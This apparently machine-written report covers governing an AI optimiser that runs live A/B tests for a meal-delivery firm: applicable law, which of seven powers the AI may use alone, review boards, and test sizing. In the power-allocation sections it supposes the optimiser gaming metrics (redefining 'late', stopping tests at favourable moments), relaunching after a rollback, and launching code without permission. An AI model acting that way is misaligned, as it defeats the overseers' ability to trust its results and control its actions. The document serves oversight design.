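EU privacy law can also affect an ordinary test, because some testing tools store a person's test group on their phone. A firm normally needs consent to store or read information on someone's phone, unless this is strictly necessary for a service they asked for. The firm can avoid the problem by assigning orders to groups on its own servers.

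### Prices and messages to customers

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids firms from misleading consumers, or leaving out important information, in ways likely to change what they decide to buy. If the optimiser tests an arrival time that the firm knows is too early, the customers who see that time are misled, even though the other customers see the firm's real estimate. The same goes for an app that advertises delivery for 3.00 euros and then adds 50 cents at checkout for the treatment group.

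Since 2022, online sellers have also had to tell EU consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. A randomly chosen fee probably doesn't count as personalised, because it doesn't depend on anything about the customer, so the firm could test random fees without this notice. A fee based on someone's past orders does count, so the firm may need to give the notice if it later uses the test results to charge different customers different fees.

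Random assignment also prevents the firm from choosing test customers by sex or ethnicity, but it doesn't prevent unequal results. Suppose most residents of the outlying districts, where two-order trips cause the longest delays, belong to an ethnic minority. The firm could then face a claim of indirect discrimination and would have to justify the rule.

### What couriers must be told

The Platform Work Directive gives couriers more specific protection. It is meant to promote transparency, fairness and human oversight in the software that manages platform work, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive*. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on a private firm, so the firm has to check what its country has passed. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026)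 reports that the German government was still drafting its law in May.

The main duties that bear on experiments are these:

- **Information.** The platform must tell couriers about automated systems that affect them, and do so before introducing changes to their working conditions or the organisation of their work.
- **Consultation.** It must consult workers' representatives before introducing automated management systems or substantially changing how it uses them.
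- **Human oversight.** It must evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years, with their representatives involved. Only a human may suspend or close a courier's account.
- **Explanation and review.** Couriers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and for a human to review the more serious ones.
- **Safety.** The platform may not use these systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

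(Some of these rules protect only couriers who count as employees.)

The directive has no exception for changes that last two weeks or affect only a randomly chosen group. In countries where it is in force, a secret bonus test would be very hard to defend, and the firm should also tell couriers about the pairing test, because it changes how they work. The bonus could also make couriers less safe, because one who has made eleven deliveries by ten o'clock stands to earn 20 euros from the next and so has a strong reason to jump a red light.

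These duties limit how freely an optimiser can work. If it tests forty changes a quarter and half affect couriers' working conditions, the firm may have to send them twenty notices. The firm could describe a whole class of changes in one notice, but the notice would need enough detail for couriers to understand what might happen to their trips and pay.

Live experiments could also affect whether couriers count as employees. *A window of opportunity at risk* explains that the directive's central innovation is to presume couriers are employees when a platform controls how they work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive largely leaves each country to define the conditions for this presumption. A firm whose software keeps changing its couriers' trips and bonuses may be supplying evidence of control, and employee status would cost the firm far more than the pairing rule could save.

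### United States: deception and unfairness

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices whether or not they are part of an experiment. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Secrecy makes harm harder to avoid, but a few late dinners would probably not meet the unfairness standard if the app gave honest arrival times.

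These powers also protect couriers. In 2021 Amazon agreed to pay $61.7 million to settle FTC charges that it had secretly used customers' tips to cover part of the pay it had promised its delivery drivers. A firm that advertises one rate of pay and tests a lower one on some couriers could face similar charges. Minimum-pay rules, such as New York City's for app-based restaurant couriers, still apply during a test.

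In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on personalised pricing. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* reports that the agency said it has no power to ban the practice outright, but warned that businesses may break the law if they don't tell consumers how they use personal data to set prices.

### State laws on prices

Since November 2025, New York has required such a notice when a business uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set the price it shows them. The notice must clearly state "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The duty depends on the use of personal data, so a purely random fee seems to fall outside it. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* reports that the state's attorney general, in a letter to Instacart, described the law as covering prices informed by a shopper's behaviour and other personal data.

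The way the software randomises prices could matter, though. Testing platforms often assign customers to prices by scrambling their account numbers, so that each customer keeps the same price throughout the test. New York's definition of personal data includes anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device, and an account number can be. The firm has a good argument that it isn't using personal data to set the price, because the scrambled number is unrelated to what the customer would pay, but this is unsettled. Randomising the price separately for each order avoids the question, but a regular customer would then see different fees on different evenings.

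The firm should record how it assigned people to test groups. Godoy (2026) reports that New York's attorney general asked Instacart how it chose the customers for its price tests. Instacart says it complies with the law. *Amidst uncertainty from FTC states zero in on dynamic and algorithmic pricing* reports that California's justice department also asked companies about pricing experiments, in letters it announced in January 2026.

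The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counted more than 100 state and federal bills on data-driven pricing introduced in 2026. Three states had passed broad laws by August, and they differ a good deal in what they mean for a meal-delivery firm:

| State | In force from | Main rule | Effect on restaurant delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 1 October 2026 | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to charge a consumer more for tax-exempt food | Little, as the rule mainly concerns groceries |
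| Connecticut | 1 July 2027 | Retailers and third-party delivery services may not set customised prices using personal data | Direct, as it covers services that deliver for restaurants |
| New Jersey | 1 August 2027 | Nobody may use personal data to vary the price of groceries | Little, as the law excludes food that restaurants prepare for immediate consumption |

All three allow exceptions, such as for certain discounts. Connecticut's exception suits a test that only lowers the fee, provided the firm prominently posts the discount and its terms. The firm mustn't raise the standard fee first to advertise a discount from it, since it would then risk being accused of deception.

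New York may go further than any of them. Its legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June 2026, but the bill hadn't reached the governor by 2 September, according to Greenberg Traurig. The bill would replace the notice with a general ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing, with exceptions that include certain discounts. Fines could reach 5,000 dollars for a first violation and 20,000 for each later one. If a court counted every order as a violation, the fines for a test on a few thousand orders could far exceed what a better fee would earn.

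Since January 2026, California has restricted pricing tools that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. A firm that buys its optimiser from a vendor should therefore find out whether the vendor feeds rivals' fees into it, because random assignment does not protect the firm against a charge of price-fixing.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act or the Platform Work Directive. Its data-protection law began as a copy of the GDPR, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restriction on automated decisions. A firm can now rely on its legitimate interests to make most of its significant decisions by software alone, if it tells people and lets them contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Consumer law remains close to the EU's, but since April 2025 the competition regulator has been able to fine firms up to 10% of worldwide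 turnover without going to court.

### The answer for each proposal

| Proposal | European Union | United States | What random assignment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-order trips | Probably not high-risk if people set the pay and trips go to the nearest courier. Couriers need notice where national law applies the Platform Work Directive | Probably lawful if arrival times are honest and pay stays above any legal minimum | Little. It prevents biased selection but not unequal delays |
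| Delivery fee | Not high-risk unless it affects pay. The firm must show the full fee and disclose personalised prices | New York requires a notice if personal data sets the fee. Connecticut's ban starts in July 2027 | A great deal. A truly random fee avoids most rules on personalised prices |
| Courier bonus | High-risk, with the main duties starting in December 2027. GDPR safeguards may apply already, and notice and consultation where national law requires them | The firm must honour advertised pay and legal minimums | Almost nothing. The rules on pay apply however the firm chooses the couriers |

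So the fee test, the hardest of the three to defend to customers, may face the fewest legal obstacles while the assignment stays random. An optimiser can easily change that, because many systems shift more people to whichever version is doing better, and some do this separately for different kinds of customer. If people who order late at night accept the higher fee and the optimiser starts showing it to them more often, it is using personal data to set a price, even if the firm still calls this a test. The firm should fix the assignment probabilities before the test and keep customer records out of the software that applies them.

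## Deciding which steps the AI system may take alone

Fixing the assignment probabilities before a fee test takes only that decision away from the optimiser, and the firm can decide separately about every other step of an experiment. It can allow or forbid the optimiser to do at least seven things: propose a change, build it, launch the test, enlarge the test, stop it, adopt the change for everyone, and alter the metrics that define success. A manager who asks only whether to "let the AI run experiments" grants or refuses all seven at once, although a bad proposal wastes a few minutes and a bad adoption can make dinners late across the city for months.

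### Seven powers

The optimiser can safely propose any number of ideas, because listing an idea doesn't delay anyone's order. But its list can limit what managers consider. If the optimiser was built to cut courier costs, a manager who chooses only from its proposals will never consider guaranteed shifts. Dispatchers and couriers should be able to add ideas to the same list.

Building means writing the code or settings for the change. AI systems do this quickly, and engineers can check the result offline, but the code can differ from the proposal. *AgentX*, which describes Kuaishou's recommendation pipeline of the same name, lists several such faults. An agent could invent a plausible data field, or write a new scoring rule without connecting it to the live service, so the rule has no effect. A test of that rule would compare the old version with itself, and the firm would conclude that a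 good idea had failed. The worst fault is a change that takes effect as soon as somebody installs it, because the system has then launched it without permission. AgentX therefore requires every new feature to be switched off when it is installed.

Launching a test is the first step that affects customers. A system that launches its own tests doesn't have to wait for Monday's meeting, but it may start one on the night of a cup final or change the trips of couriers who are already in another test. Such conflicts are common. In a three-week trial of AgentX, nearly two-thirds of the rejected ideas failed because another experiment or part of the service already controlled the same setting.

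The optimiser can reasonably ramp up a test by itself, raising its share of orders in stages with a check at each stage, up to a ceiling that a person has set. Ramp-up is less mechanical than it looks, because going from 5% of orders to 40% exposes eight times as many customers, perhaps on the basis of a few days' data, and delays caused by shared couriers may appear only once many trips are paired.

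Stopping a test is the safest step to let the optimiser take alone, because it returns everyone to the service they had before. If the optimiser needlessly stops a good test of two-order trips, the firm loses the saving on 2,000 orders, about 360 euros a day, and has to run the test again. Software can also react at eight on a Friday evening, when the manager who approved the test is out. In the demonstration by AWS, monitoring software detected a simulated rise in errors and put everyone back on the old version within seconds. The dashboard showed error rates of 0.507% and 0.498% on samples of about 500 each, a gap of far less than one error. The alarm may therefore be oversensitive, but that matters little when it only stops a test.

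The optimiser should stop tests only for harm, though. If it can also end a test on the day the figures look best, it can choose the result. Permission to stop a test should not include permission to restart it. After the reversal in the AWS demonstration, the agent revised its change and tried again. In a real shop, this could expose customers to several versions of a bad idea before any person heard about the first.

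Adopting a change for everyone removes the control group, so the firm can no longer measure any harm the change does unless it keeps some orders on the old rule. Each day of waiting for a manager forgoes up to 7,200 euros. But a rule that raises lateness by two points costs a net 2,400 euros a day, so three days of it cancel the gain from adopting a day sooner, and it might run for months. A manager can also read complaints, talk to dispatchers and notice harm that no guardrail covers.

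The power to change metrics is the most dangerous, because the limits on all the other powers depend on those metrics. Suppose the firm counts an order as late when it arrives more than five minutes after the promised time. An optimiser that could raise this to ten minutes would cut the late rate without delivering any meal sooner or breaching any guardrail. It could do this simply by searching for whatever improves the score, with no intention to deceive. The firm should still consider metrics the optimiser suggests, since it may find one that predicts repeat orders better than lateness does. A person can then decide whether to use that metric, but only in tests that haven't begun.

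### How YouTube divides the work

YouTube has given two AI agents most of these powers over the software that ranks videos on its watch page. That software learns from a "reward", a formula that scores recommendations by signals such as how long people watch. Wang and colleagues built the agents to improve the software. The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose new versions, start their training and score them on past data. The online agent runs once a day. It reads a journal of everything tried so far, including any live results, and ranks the candidates. A candidate gets live traffic when it enters the top group, and its test ends when it drops out. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

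The agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 under the manual process, and the engineers' time per experiment falls from 1 to 10 hours to zero. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and Wang and colleagues don't state how many of the 100 experiments reach viewers. The language models cost about $20,000 over six months.

Each successful change brought only a small gain. On the main part of YouTube where the agents worked, seven changes moved a site-wide metric by between −0.02% and +0.06%, and four of them clearly raised it. The local metric rose by 0.06–0.21%. One change elsewhere on YouTube raised its local metric by 1.1%. On the site-wide metric, the agents' improvements beat an average of 64% of the changes that the manual process had launched in the previous six months, so gains of this size are normal on a service that engineers have tuned for years. A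 firm with 40,000 orders a day couldn't detect gains this small, so it has much less use for a hundred tests a week.

The agents also have some power over the metrics. In one case, an agent rewrote the reward to include a signal for whether the viewer was actively engaging with the site. The new formula beat the engineers' version in live tests, and Wang and colleagues praise the agent's ability to "redefine the business logic of success". People still chose the top-level metrics that decided which formula was better, so the agent changed what the ranking software learns from but not how YouTube judges it. This safeguard works only against harms that the top-level metrics measure. A formula that favours engagement might improve all of those metrics while causing some viewers to lose sleep.

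In another case, the agents tuned four settings of the reward in two weeks, after engineers had tried for months without success. The agents used only live tests and no offline score, so viewers were exposed to the bad settings as well as the good ones. The delivery firm can rule out this kind of search by requiring every candidate to pass an offline check before it is tested live.

### Where AgentX keeps people in charge

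AgentX gives people more to do. Its agents generate and screen ideas, and a person then approves, revises, defers or rejects each shortlisted idea before any agent writes code. The published instructions forbid the launch agent to create a live test. It must ask a person to create one, and then it fills in the settings and looks for a group of users that no other test is using. A person must also authorise the staged rollout.

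Software provides further checks. A whitelist lets the agents change only the settings within their remit. Each change first goes to a limited share of traffic for a minimum period, and the rollout stops if monitoring detects instability.

When the results come in, an agent returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard. To earn a "keep", a change must raise the main metric by a minimum amount, with statistical significance, and do no unacceptable damage elsewhere. Severe harm to a guardrail metric blocks the change, and moderate harm sends it to people for review, while other metrics are only monitored. A change can still pass this review if its gain is "large enough to justify the externality". In the three-week trial, 374 ideas led to 100 launched experiments and ten changes fit for full release. Those in the main feed increased the time people spent in the app by 0.561%.

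Such an exception path is useful because guardrails can raise false alarms. If a firm tracks 20 independent guardrails and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change will set off at least one of them 64% of the time. A rule that blocked every change that set off a guardrail would block most of the good ones. To reduce false alarms, AgentX also combines several business objectives into one score, so a gain in one can offset a dip in another.

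But the people who gain are often not the people who lose. With two-order trips, the firm keeps the saving while customers wait and couriers earn less. If a large enough saving can justify an exception, the guardrail no longer sets a fixed limit on harm, and an optimiser that searches for changes that pass will find plenty with large savings and moderate harm. The delivery firm can reduce false alarms by using fewer guardrails or running longer tests. If it also wants to allow exceptions, the manager whose budget gets the saving shouldn't grant them, and the firm shouldn't allow any for couriers' safety or lost pay.

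The published systems divide the seven powers quite differently, and the last column gives a division that would suit the delivery firm's pairing tests.

| Power | YouTube | *AgentX* | AWS demonstration | Two-order trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | AI, from an engineer's initial idea | AI, then a person approves | AI, from a team's goal | Optimiser and staff |
| Build | AI | AI, switched off by default | AI, with automated review | Optimiser, switched off by default |
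| Launch | AI | A person creates the test and AI sets it up | AI | Optimiser, within a standing permission |
| Enlarge | Not specified | AI, when a person authorises it | AI | Optimiser, up to a ceiling |
| Stop | AI | Monitoring can halt a rollout | Monitoring software | Optimiser, monitoring software or staff on duty |
| Adopt for everyone | Engineers review the metrics | AI gives a verdict, then a launch review follows | Automatic | Responsible manager |
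| Change the metrics | AI may rewrite the reward but not the top-level metrics | Each business area has its own guardrails | The team picks the goal, and the error rate stays a guardrail | People only |

### Putting the limits in software

A limit on what the optimiser may do alone is only useful if the optimiser can't exceed it. YouTube's online agent receives its guardrails in its prompt, the written instructions for a language model. The published prompt includes an instruction to keep a certain metric from rising by more than 1%. A language model can misread or overlook such an instruction. Wang and colleagues don't describe any separate software that would block a test that breaks the limit, though YouTube may well have some.

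The AWS design puts important limits in code. The agent can write and release changes only through a server that reaches one code repository, one branch and one application. The designers put the limits there because, unlike a prompt, they "cannot be misinterpreted". However, the design's published instructions let the agent skip the review of its code if it runs unattended and no reviewer is available, which is when a review would matter most.

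The delivery firm can place a small program, which the optimiser can't edit, between the optimiser and the dispatch system. The optimiser submits a request that specifies the rule, the share of orders and the dates. The program compares the request with the firm's written permission, rejects anything outside it and records the decision. The program can check numbers and settings, but it can't reliably detect misleading messages, so a person has to approve messages to customers.

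### Sorting tests by risk

The AI system needs rules for which tests it may approve alone and which need a person's approval. Facebook faced a similar question in 2014, after the outcry over its experiment with emotional posts. It conceded that it should have considered non-experimental methods and that the study would have benefited from review by "a wider and more senior group of people".

*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes the process the company then used. Employees had to take every proposed study to a research lead with training in ethics. The lead could quickly approve a routine product test, such as one on the size or colour of a button. Studies of particular groups of people, or of deeply personal subjects, went to a group of five experts in research, ethics, law and policy. Such a study could begin only when all five agreed that the benefits were clear and the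 researchers had dealt with the possible harms. Leads could also send the group any other study they were unsure about.

The meal delivery firm should sort its tests by how they could affect people. Sorting them by subject would work badly because a bonus test, for example, involves nothing deeply personal but can cost a courier 150 euros in two weeks.

| Risk tier | Tests in it | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
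| Routine | Changes to routes or pairing that can cause only small delays and leave prices and the pay formula alone | Nobody individually, because a standing permission covers them |
| Elevated | New kinds of operational change, or routine changes that go beyond the standing permission | A named manager, each time |
| High | Anything that alters prices, pay, bonuses, couriers' ratings or messages to customers | The review board, each time |
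| Forbidden | Deception, fees the firm would never charge everyone, pay based on a courier's past acceptances | Nobody |

The optimiser shouldn't choose the tier. The program can assign it based on the settings a change touches, so any change to the fee table goes to the board, even if the optimiser has labelled it a routing improvement. A change that fits no tier also goes to the board.

### Who reviews, who answers and who can stop a test

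The idea of a review board for companies predates Facebook's board. A gap in the research rules lets companies experiment on customers without a board's approval. To address it, *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (Calo, 2013) proposed a small committee of employees with different training, such as law and engineering, who would follow rules fixed in advance. Calo thought university-style boards unsuitable because companies have to work fast and protect trade secrets.

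The committee could quickly approve work clearly meant to benefit consumers. It would examine more closely a study such as one of how long cinemagoers will sit through commercials before they demand a refund. A test of how high a delivery fee can go before customers give up deserves the same scrutiny.

Calo hoped that such boards would prevent scandals, make the study of consumers more legitimate and perhaps earn companies some protection from regulators, but admitted that companies would have many opportunities to game them. Every member works for the company that profits from the tests, which is an obvious weakness. Facebook requires unanimity, which helps a little because one sceptic can block a study, but the company still chooses the members. Jackman does not say how many studies the group refused, so it is hard to tell how strict it was. The delivery firm should give seats to a courier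 representative and someone from customer support, and let either of them block a test.

The board needs a register of every test, including the failures. Before each test starts, the program should record its reason, groups, dates, metrics and approver, and add the result afterwards. The optimiser may read the register but not edit it. AgentX keeps a similar record of failed experiments and their causes so that its agents don't repeat them.

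A register also shows harm that no single test reveals. Suppose the firm adopts five pairing changes in a row, and each raises the share of late orders by 0.9 percentage points. Each change stays within the one-point guardrail because its test compares the new rule only with the previous one, but together they raise the share of late orders from 10% to 14.5%. The board should therefore compare the current late rate with the rate on the day it granted the permission.

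Every permission needs a named manager who answers for all the tests run under it, including those nobody foresaw when it was signed. If that manager leaves, the permission lapses until somebody else signs. Each shift should also have a named person, probably the senior dispatcher, who can stop any test immediately without giving a reason and whose bonus doesn't depend on courier costs. The firm should rehearse a stop before the first test, much as the AWS team did with its simulated errors.

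Besides having a seat at the board's occasional meetings, courier representatives should be able to read the register and send any test to the board, because couriers will often notice a problem before it appears in the metrics. The evaluation every two years in the EU's platform-work rules is too infrequent to catch these problems promptly, since 320 tests could run between evaluations at a rate of forty a quarter.

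The firm can have an outside auditor compare each entry in a random sample from the register with the raw delivery records, the stop log and customers' complaints. If the optimiser runs 160 tests a year and a tenth of them break the permission, a sample of 20 will include at least one of these about 90% of the time. The auditor should report to the board, not to the team that runs the optimiser.

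### When review becomes a bottleneck or a formality

An engineer might object that review can't keep up with an optimiser that proposes a hundred tests a week. Spending half an hour on each would take 50 hours a week and delay the tests. Cutting that to three minutes would bring the total down to five hours, but reviewers would catch almost no problems.

Meta's plans give some support to this worry. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, report from internal documents that the company intended to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks. In most cases a product team would fill in a questionnaire and get an "instant decision". People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that some earlier self-assessments had become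 "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", and that product managers aren't rewarded for reviewing privacy. Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, but the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as risks to young people. This evidence is about plans and insiders' fears, and doesn't show that harm increased.

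Over three weeks of AgentX's trial, the number of experiments running at once rose from 15 to 60, and the share of ideas that passed review rose from 15% to 45%. *AgentX* credits the system's growing experience for the higher pass rate, but the rate could also have risen because reviewers were tired or hurried. Changes fit for release rose from two a week to five but fell per running experiment, though the numbers are tiny and results lag behind launches.

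Only about three of the 268 rejected ideas failed because of a weak hypothesis or a risk to a guardrail. This count may understate the reviewers' concern about harm, since each idea had only one recorded reason and a clash over settings took precedence. Still, the screening seems to have served mainly to keep experiments from clashing over settings.

AgentX can also rewrite the instructions of its own agents, and its developers have tried this on the agent that screens ideas. The system keeps a rewrite only if it scores better on replayed tasks and a safety check confirms that the requirements for human review are intact. The delivery firm would do better not to let the optimiser change the screening rules at all.

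The number of orders will probably limit the firm's testing before reviewers' time does. If each test uses a tenth of orders for two weeks, and no order is in two tests, the firm can start at most five tests a week. (Large platforms let tests overlap, but tests that share couriers could interfere with each other.) Reviewing each one for an hour would take five hours a week. A standing permission reduces the work further, because people examine a class of tests carefully once, the program checks each test against the limits, and people read a random sample afterwards.

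Reviewers can also work faster if they have a narrower question. In *A/B Agent*, Kuaishou's experts look only for system-level risks and let the live test measure the benefit. The delivery firm's reviewers could likewise let the test measure the expected saving and spend their hour on who might get hurt.

If the reviewers fall behind, a proposal still has to wait for their approval before it runs, so that a backlog slows the optimiser down instead of shortening the reviews. The firm can check whether the reviews have become a formality by planting a few bad proposals, such as a routing rule that hides a small fee change, and counting how many are approved. A reviewer who approves four out of five planted proposals isn't reviewing them. The firm can't learn this from real proposals alone, because a reviewer who approves forty in a row may have seen forty good ones.

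### A standing permission for two-order trips

The firm could adopt the following text for its pairing tests. The numerical limits are examples, and the firm has to work out its own.

1. **Scope.** The optimiser may test rules that decide which two orders travel together. It may not test trips with three or more orders, or alter fees, the pay formula, bonuses, ratings, messages or the way the app calculates arrival times.
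2. **Responsibility.** The head of delivery operations grants this permission and answers for every test under it. The senior dispatcher on duty may stop any test at any time.
3. **Before each test.** The rule must pass replay and simulation. The optimiser must enter in the register what it expects to happen to customers, couriers and restaurants.
4. **Size.** Separate software assigns orders at random. The treatment group starts at 1% of orders, and the optimiser may raise it in stages to 5% if all guardrails hold. A test lasts at most 14 days, and only one pairing test may run at a time.
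5. **Exclusions.** Customers who have opted out of paired trips never enter a test.
6. **Guardrails.** Late orders may not exceed the control group's rate by more than one percentage point overall, or by more than three points in any district. No more than 2% of couriers may lose over 5% of their usual weekly income. Software that the optimiser can't edit calculates these figures.
7. **Stopping.** The optimiser and the monitoring software must each stop a test that breaks a guardrail. Only the head of delivery operations may restart it.
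8. **Adoption.** The optimiser may recommend a rule. The head of delivery operations decides, after reading the results for each district and for couriers' earnings.
9. **Metrics.** The optimiser may suggest new metrics or limits but may not change them.
10. **Couriers.** Their representatives comment on this permission before it takes effect and may read the register. Couriers receive notice of what may change. Ratings from tested orders don't count.
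11. **Expiry.** This permission ends after three months, after ten tests, or when the firm changes the optimiser's underlying model or instructions. It also ends if two tests break a guardrail.

A person should launch each of the first three tests, even if the program has accepted the request. The firm can then compare what the optimiser wrote in the register with what happened in those tests before letting it launch any alone.

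The expiry clause mentions the model because a different model can behave very differently in the same job. Wang and colleagues had a larger and a smaller version of Google's Gemini model try to improve YouTube's training method, with six runs of 70 ideas for each model. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the larger model averaged −0.84 and the smaller one +0.85. Hiding the results of past experiments from the larger model made it slightly worse than the smaller one, at +1.05. These scores measure how well the models improved the software, not how safely they behaved. Still, a firm that has checked one version of an optimiser has little reason to assume the next will propose the same kinds of change.

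### Why the fee and the bonus need their own approval

A standing permission works for pairing because the firm can state the likely harm in advance and keep it small by limiting the number of orders. But even a small fee test can make the firm lose the trust of all its customers. The details of a fee test also matter more, because a general permission for "fee tests" would cover a reduction, an increase and a higher fee for people who order late at night, which need quite different safeguards.

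The board therefore needs to see the actual fees, who might pay them, how the software assigns them, and the message customers will get afterwards. It should also see the results of earlier fee tests, because an optimiser that gets approval for 3.20 euros, then 3.40, then 3.60 can find out how much customers will put up with through a series of tests that each look harmless. The optimiser may still propose fees and do the offline work, and the monitoring software may stop a test, but a person should launch each test.

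In a bonus test, the exact target determines which couriers lose. A target of twelve deliveries hurts those who usually make ten or eleven, but a target of nine with a smaller bonus would hurt the fastest riders. So the board has to examine each version, with courier representatives present, and decide whether the firm will make up the losses. The optimiser should never have access to individual couriers' records.

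Even letting the optimiser stop a bonus test needs care, because couriers may be partway to earning the bonus. If it ends the test at ten in the evening, a courier who has made eleven of the twelve deliveries needed for a 20-euro bonus loses the money. The approval should require the firm to honour any bonus that a courier has already started working towards. If the test is making couriers ride dangerously, the firm should end it at once and pay those couriers the 20 euros anyway.

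## Setting the size, limits and stopping rules of a test

Under the standing permission, a pairing test starts with 1% of orders, grows to 5% at most and ends within 14 days. Small, short tests limit the number of late dinners, but if a test is too small, nobody can tell whether it is making dinners late. The firm can use simple arithmetic to check whether a test is large enough before it starts.

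### How many orders a test needs

For a yes-or-no outcome such as lateness, each group needs roughly this many orders:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the usual late rate and d is the smallest change the firm wants to detect. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rule uses the industry's customary settings, which are a 5% chance of a false alarm when the change does nothing and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d.

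*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) shows where the 16 comes from. The typical chance difference between two groups of n orders is √(2p(1 − p)/n). A real change must be about 2.8 times that size for the test to detect it four times out of five (1.96 to rule out chance, plus 0.84 in case luck hides part of the effect). Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result gives 15.7, which people round up to 16.

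To detect a rise in lateness from 10% to 11%, the firm needs 16 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.01², or 14,400 orders in each group. At 5% of traffic, the treatment group gets 2,000 orders a day, so the test takes about a week.

| Smallest rise the test can detect | Orders per group | Days at 5% of orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 57,600 | 29 |
| 1 point | 14,400 | 7 |
| 2 points | 3,600 | 2 |
| 6 points | 400 | Less than 1 |

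The last row also applies to a one-day stage at 1%, with 400 treated orders and an equal control group. If the new rule adds two points of lateness, that stage makes eight extra orders late and has about a one-in-six chance of detecting the problem. It can catch a gross fault, such as software that sends couriers to closed restaurants, but it is too small to test whether pairing makes food late. Running it for that purpose would expose customers to late deliveries without giving the firm a useful answer.

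The guardrail usually needs more orders than the primary metric. If courier costs vary by about 3 euros from order to order, the firm needs only 4,400 orders per group to detect the hoped-for saving of 0.18 euros (the same formula, with 3² in place of p(1 − p)). A firm that sized the test for the saving would finish in a little over two days, with too few orders to reliably detect a rise in lateness smaller than 1.8 points.

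A rise is even harder to detect in small districts. The permission forbids a rise of more than three points in any district, but a district with 2% of the city's orders has only 560 treated orders in 14 days, so the test can only detect a rise of about five points or more there. If the firm combines the outlying districts, which have a tenth of all orders, it can detect a rise of 2.3 points across the group.

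### What small tests get wrong

When a small test finds a statistically significant effect, it usually overstates the effect's size. With 400 orders per group, only a measured difference of more than 4.2 points is significant. A real rise of one point can therefore reach significance only if chance makes it look at least four times as large.

Kohavi and colleagues investigated a published experiment, with 919 visits, in which rounding the corners of a website's buttons seemed to raise clicks by 55%. The formula requires over 20,000 users per version to detect even a 10% relative improvement. In three new tests, each with about two million users or more, the estimated gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and chance could explain all of them.

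A small test that finds nothing can do more damage, because people take it as proof of safety. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026) criticises this habit. Cheap software is leading to more experiments that aim only to leave the main metrics unharmed, and the paper points instead to medical trial designs that limit the expected harm.

Suppose the two groups have the same late rate after the one-day stage at 1%. If the firm had no prior view of the effect, the true rise could still easily be three or four points. The expected harm, averaged over the possible effects with any improvement counted as zero, is 0.85 of a point, or nearly 340 extra late orders a day after a launch. With the same tied result after 14,400 orders per group, the expected harm falls to 56 extra late orders a day.

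### When both groups share couriers

The calculations so far assume that one order's treatment doesn't affect other orders. Suppose a two-order trip keeps a courier busy for an extra ten minutes, so the next customer has to wait. If only 5% of orders are in the treatment group, that customer will be outside it 19 times out of 20. The delay therefore affects treated and untreated orders alike, and the difference between the groups hardly changes. The firm would then launch the rule and discover only afterwards that it delays everyone's orders.

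Interference can also make a change look better than it is. Kastelman and Ramesh give the example of a new dispatch rule that avoids long deliveries. The new rule looks faster because it leaves the long ones to the old rule.

One remedy is to assign whole areas to the old or new rule for the entire test, so that most couriers work under a single rule. But a city has few areas, and they differ in traffic, restaurants and distance. The other remedy is a switchback test, in which software randomly chooses the rule for each area in each time window. Kastelman and Ramesh reported in 2018 that DoorDash typically used 30-minute windows and roughly city-sized areas.

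*Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing a window length between switching often, which keeps the two groups balanced over time, and waiting for the effects of the last assignment to fade. A two-order trip can take 35 minutes, so with half-hour windows many couriers would still be finishing trips assigned under one rule when the next began. The delivery firm would do better with 90-minute windows.

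The price of a switchback test is a larger sample. Fifty orders in one area on one wet evening share the same rain and the same slow kitchens, so they carry less information than fifty orders from all over the city. Pankratev (2026), in *Powerful Switchback Experiments*, works out how much less. Compared with a simple test in which orders don't affect each other, the number of orders grows by this factor:

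1 + (average orders per cell) × (shared variation) × (1 + cv²)

A cell is one area in one time window. Shared variation is the part of the outcome's variation that comes from conditions common to a whole area or time window. The cv is the standard deviation of cell sizes divided by their average, and it measures how unequal the cells are in size.

If the firm divides the city into 100 zones and the day into eight windows, it has 800 cells averaging 50 orders each. With 2% shared variation and a cv of 1, the factor is 1 + 50 × 0.02 × 2, or 3. The test now needs 43,200 orders per group and takes about three weeks instead of one.

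The increase can be much larger than threefold. In Pankratev's example, with an average of 20 orders per cell, 20% shared variation and cell sizes with a cv of 1.5, the factor is 14, which would stretch the firm's test to 100 days. Collecting more orders in the same cells barely helps, so the firm needs more cells, cells of more equal size, or a way to subtract the shared variation.

The firm can subtract the predictable part of each cell's lateness by predicting it from things the new rule can't influence, such as rain and the time of day, and comparing only what the prediction doesn't explain. In simulations, *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (Pankratev, 2026) found that the most efficient method needed about three days to reach the usual 80% chance of detection, against two weeks without adjustment. If the firm's predictions removed half the variance, its three-week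 test would take 11 days.

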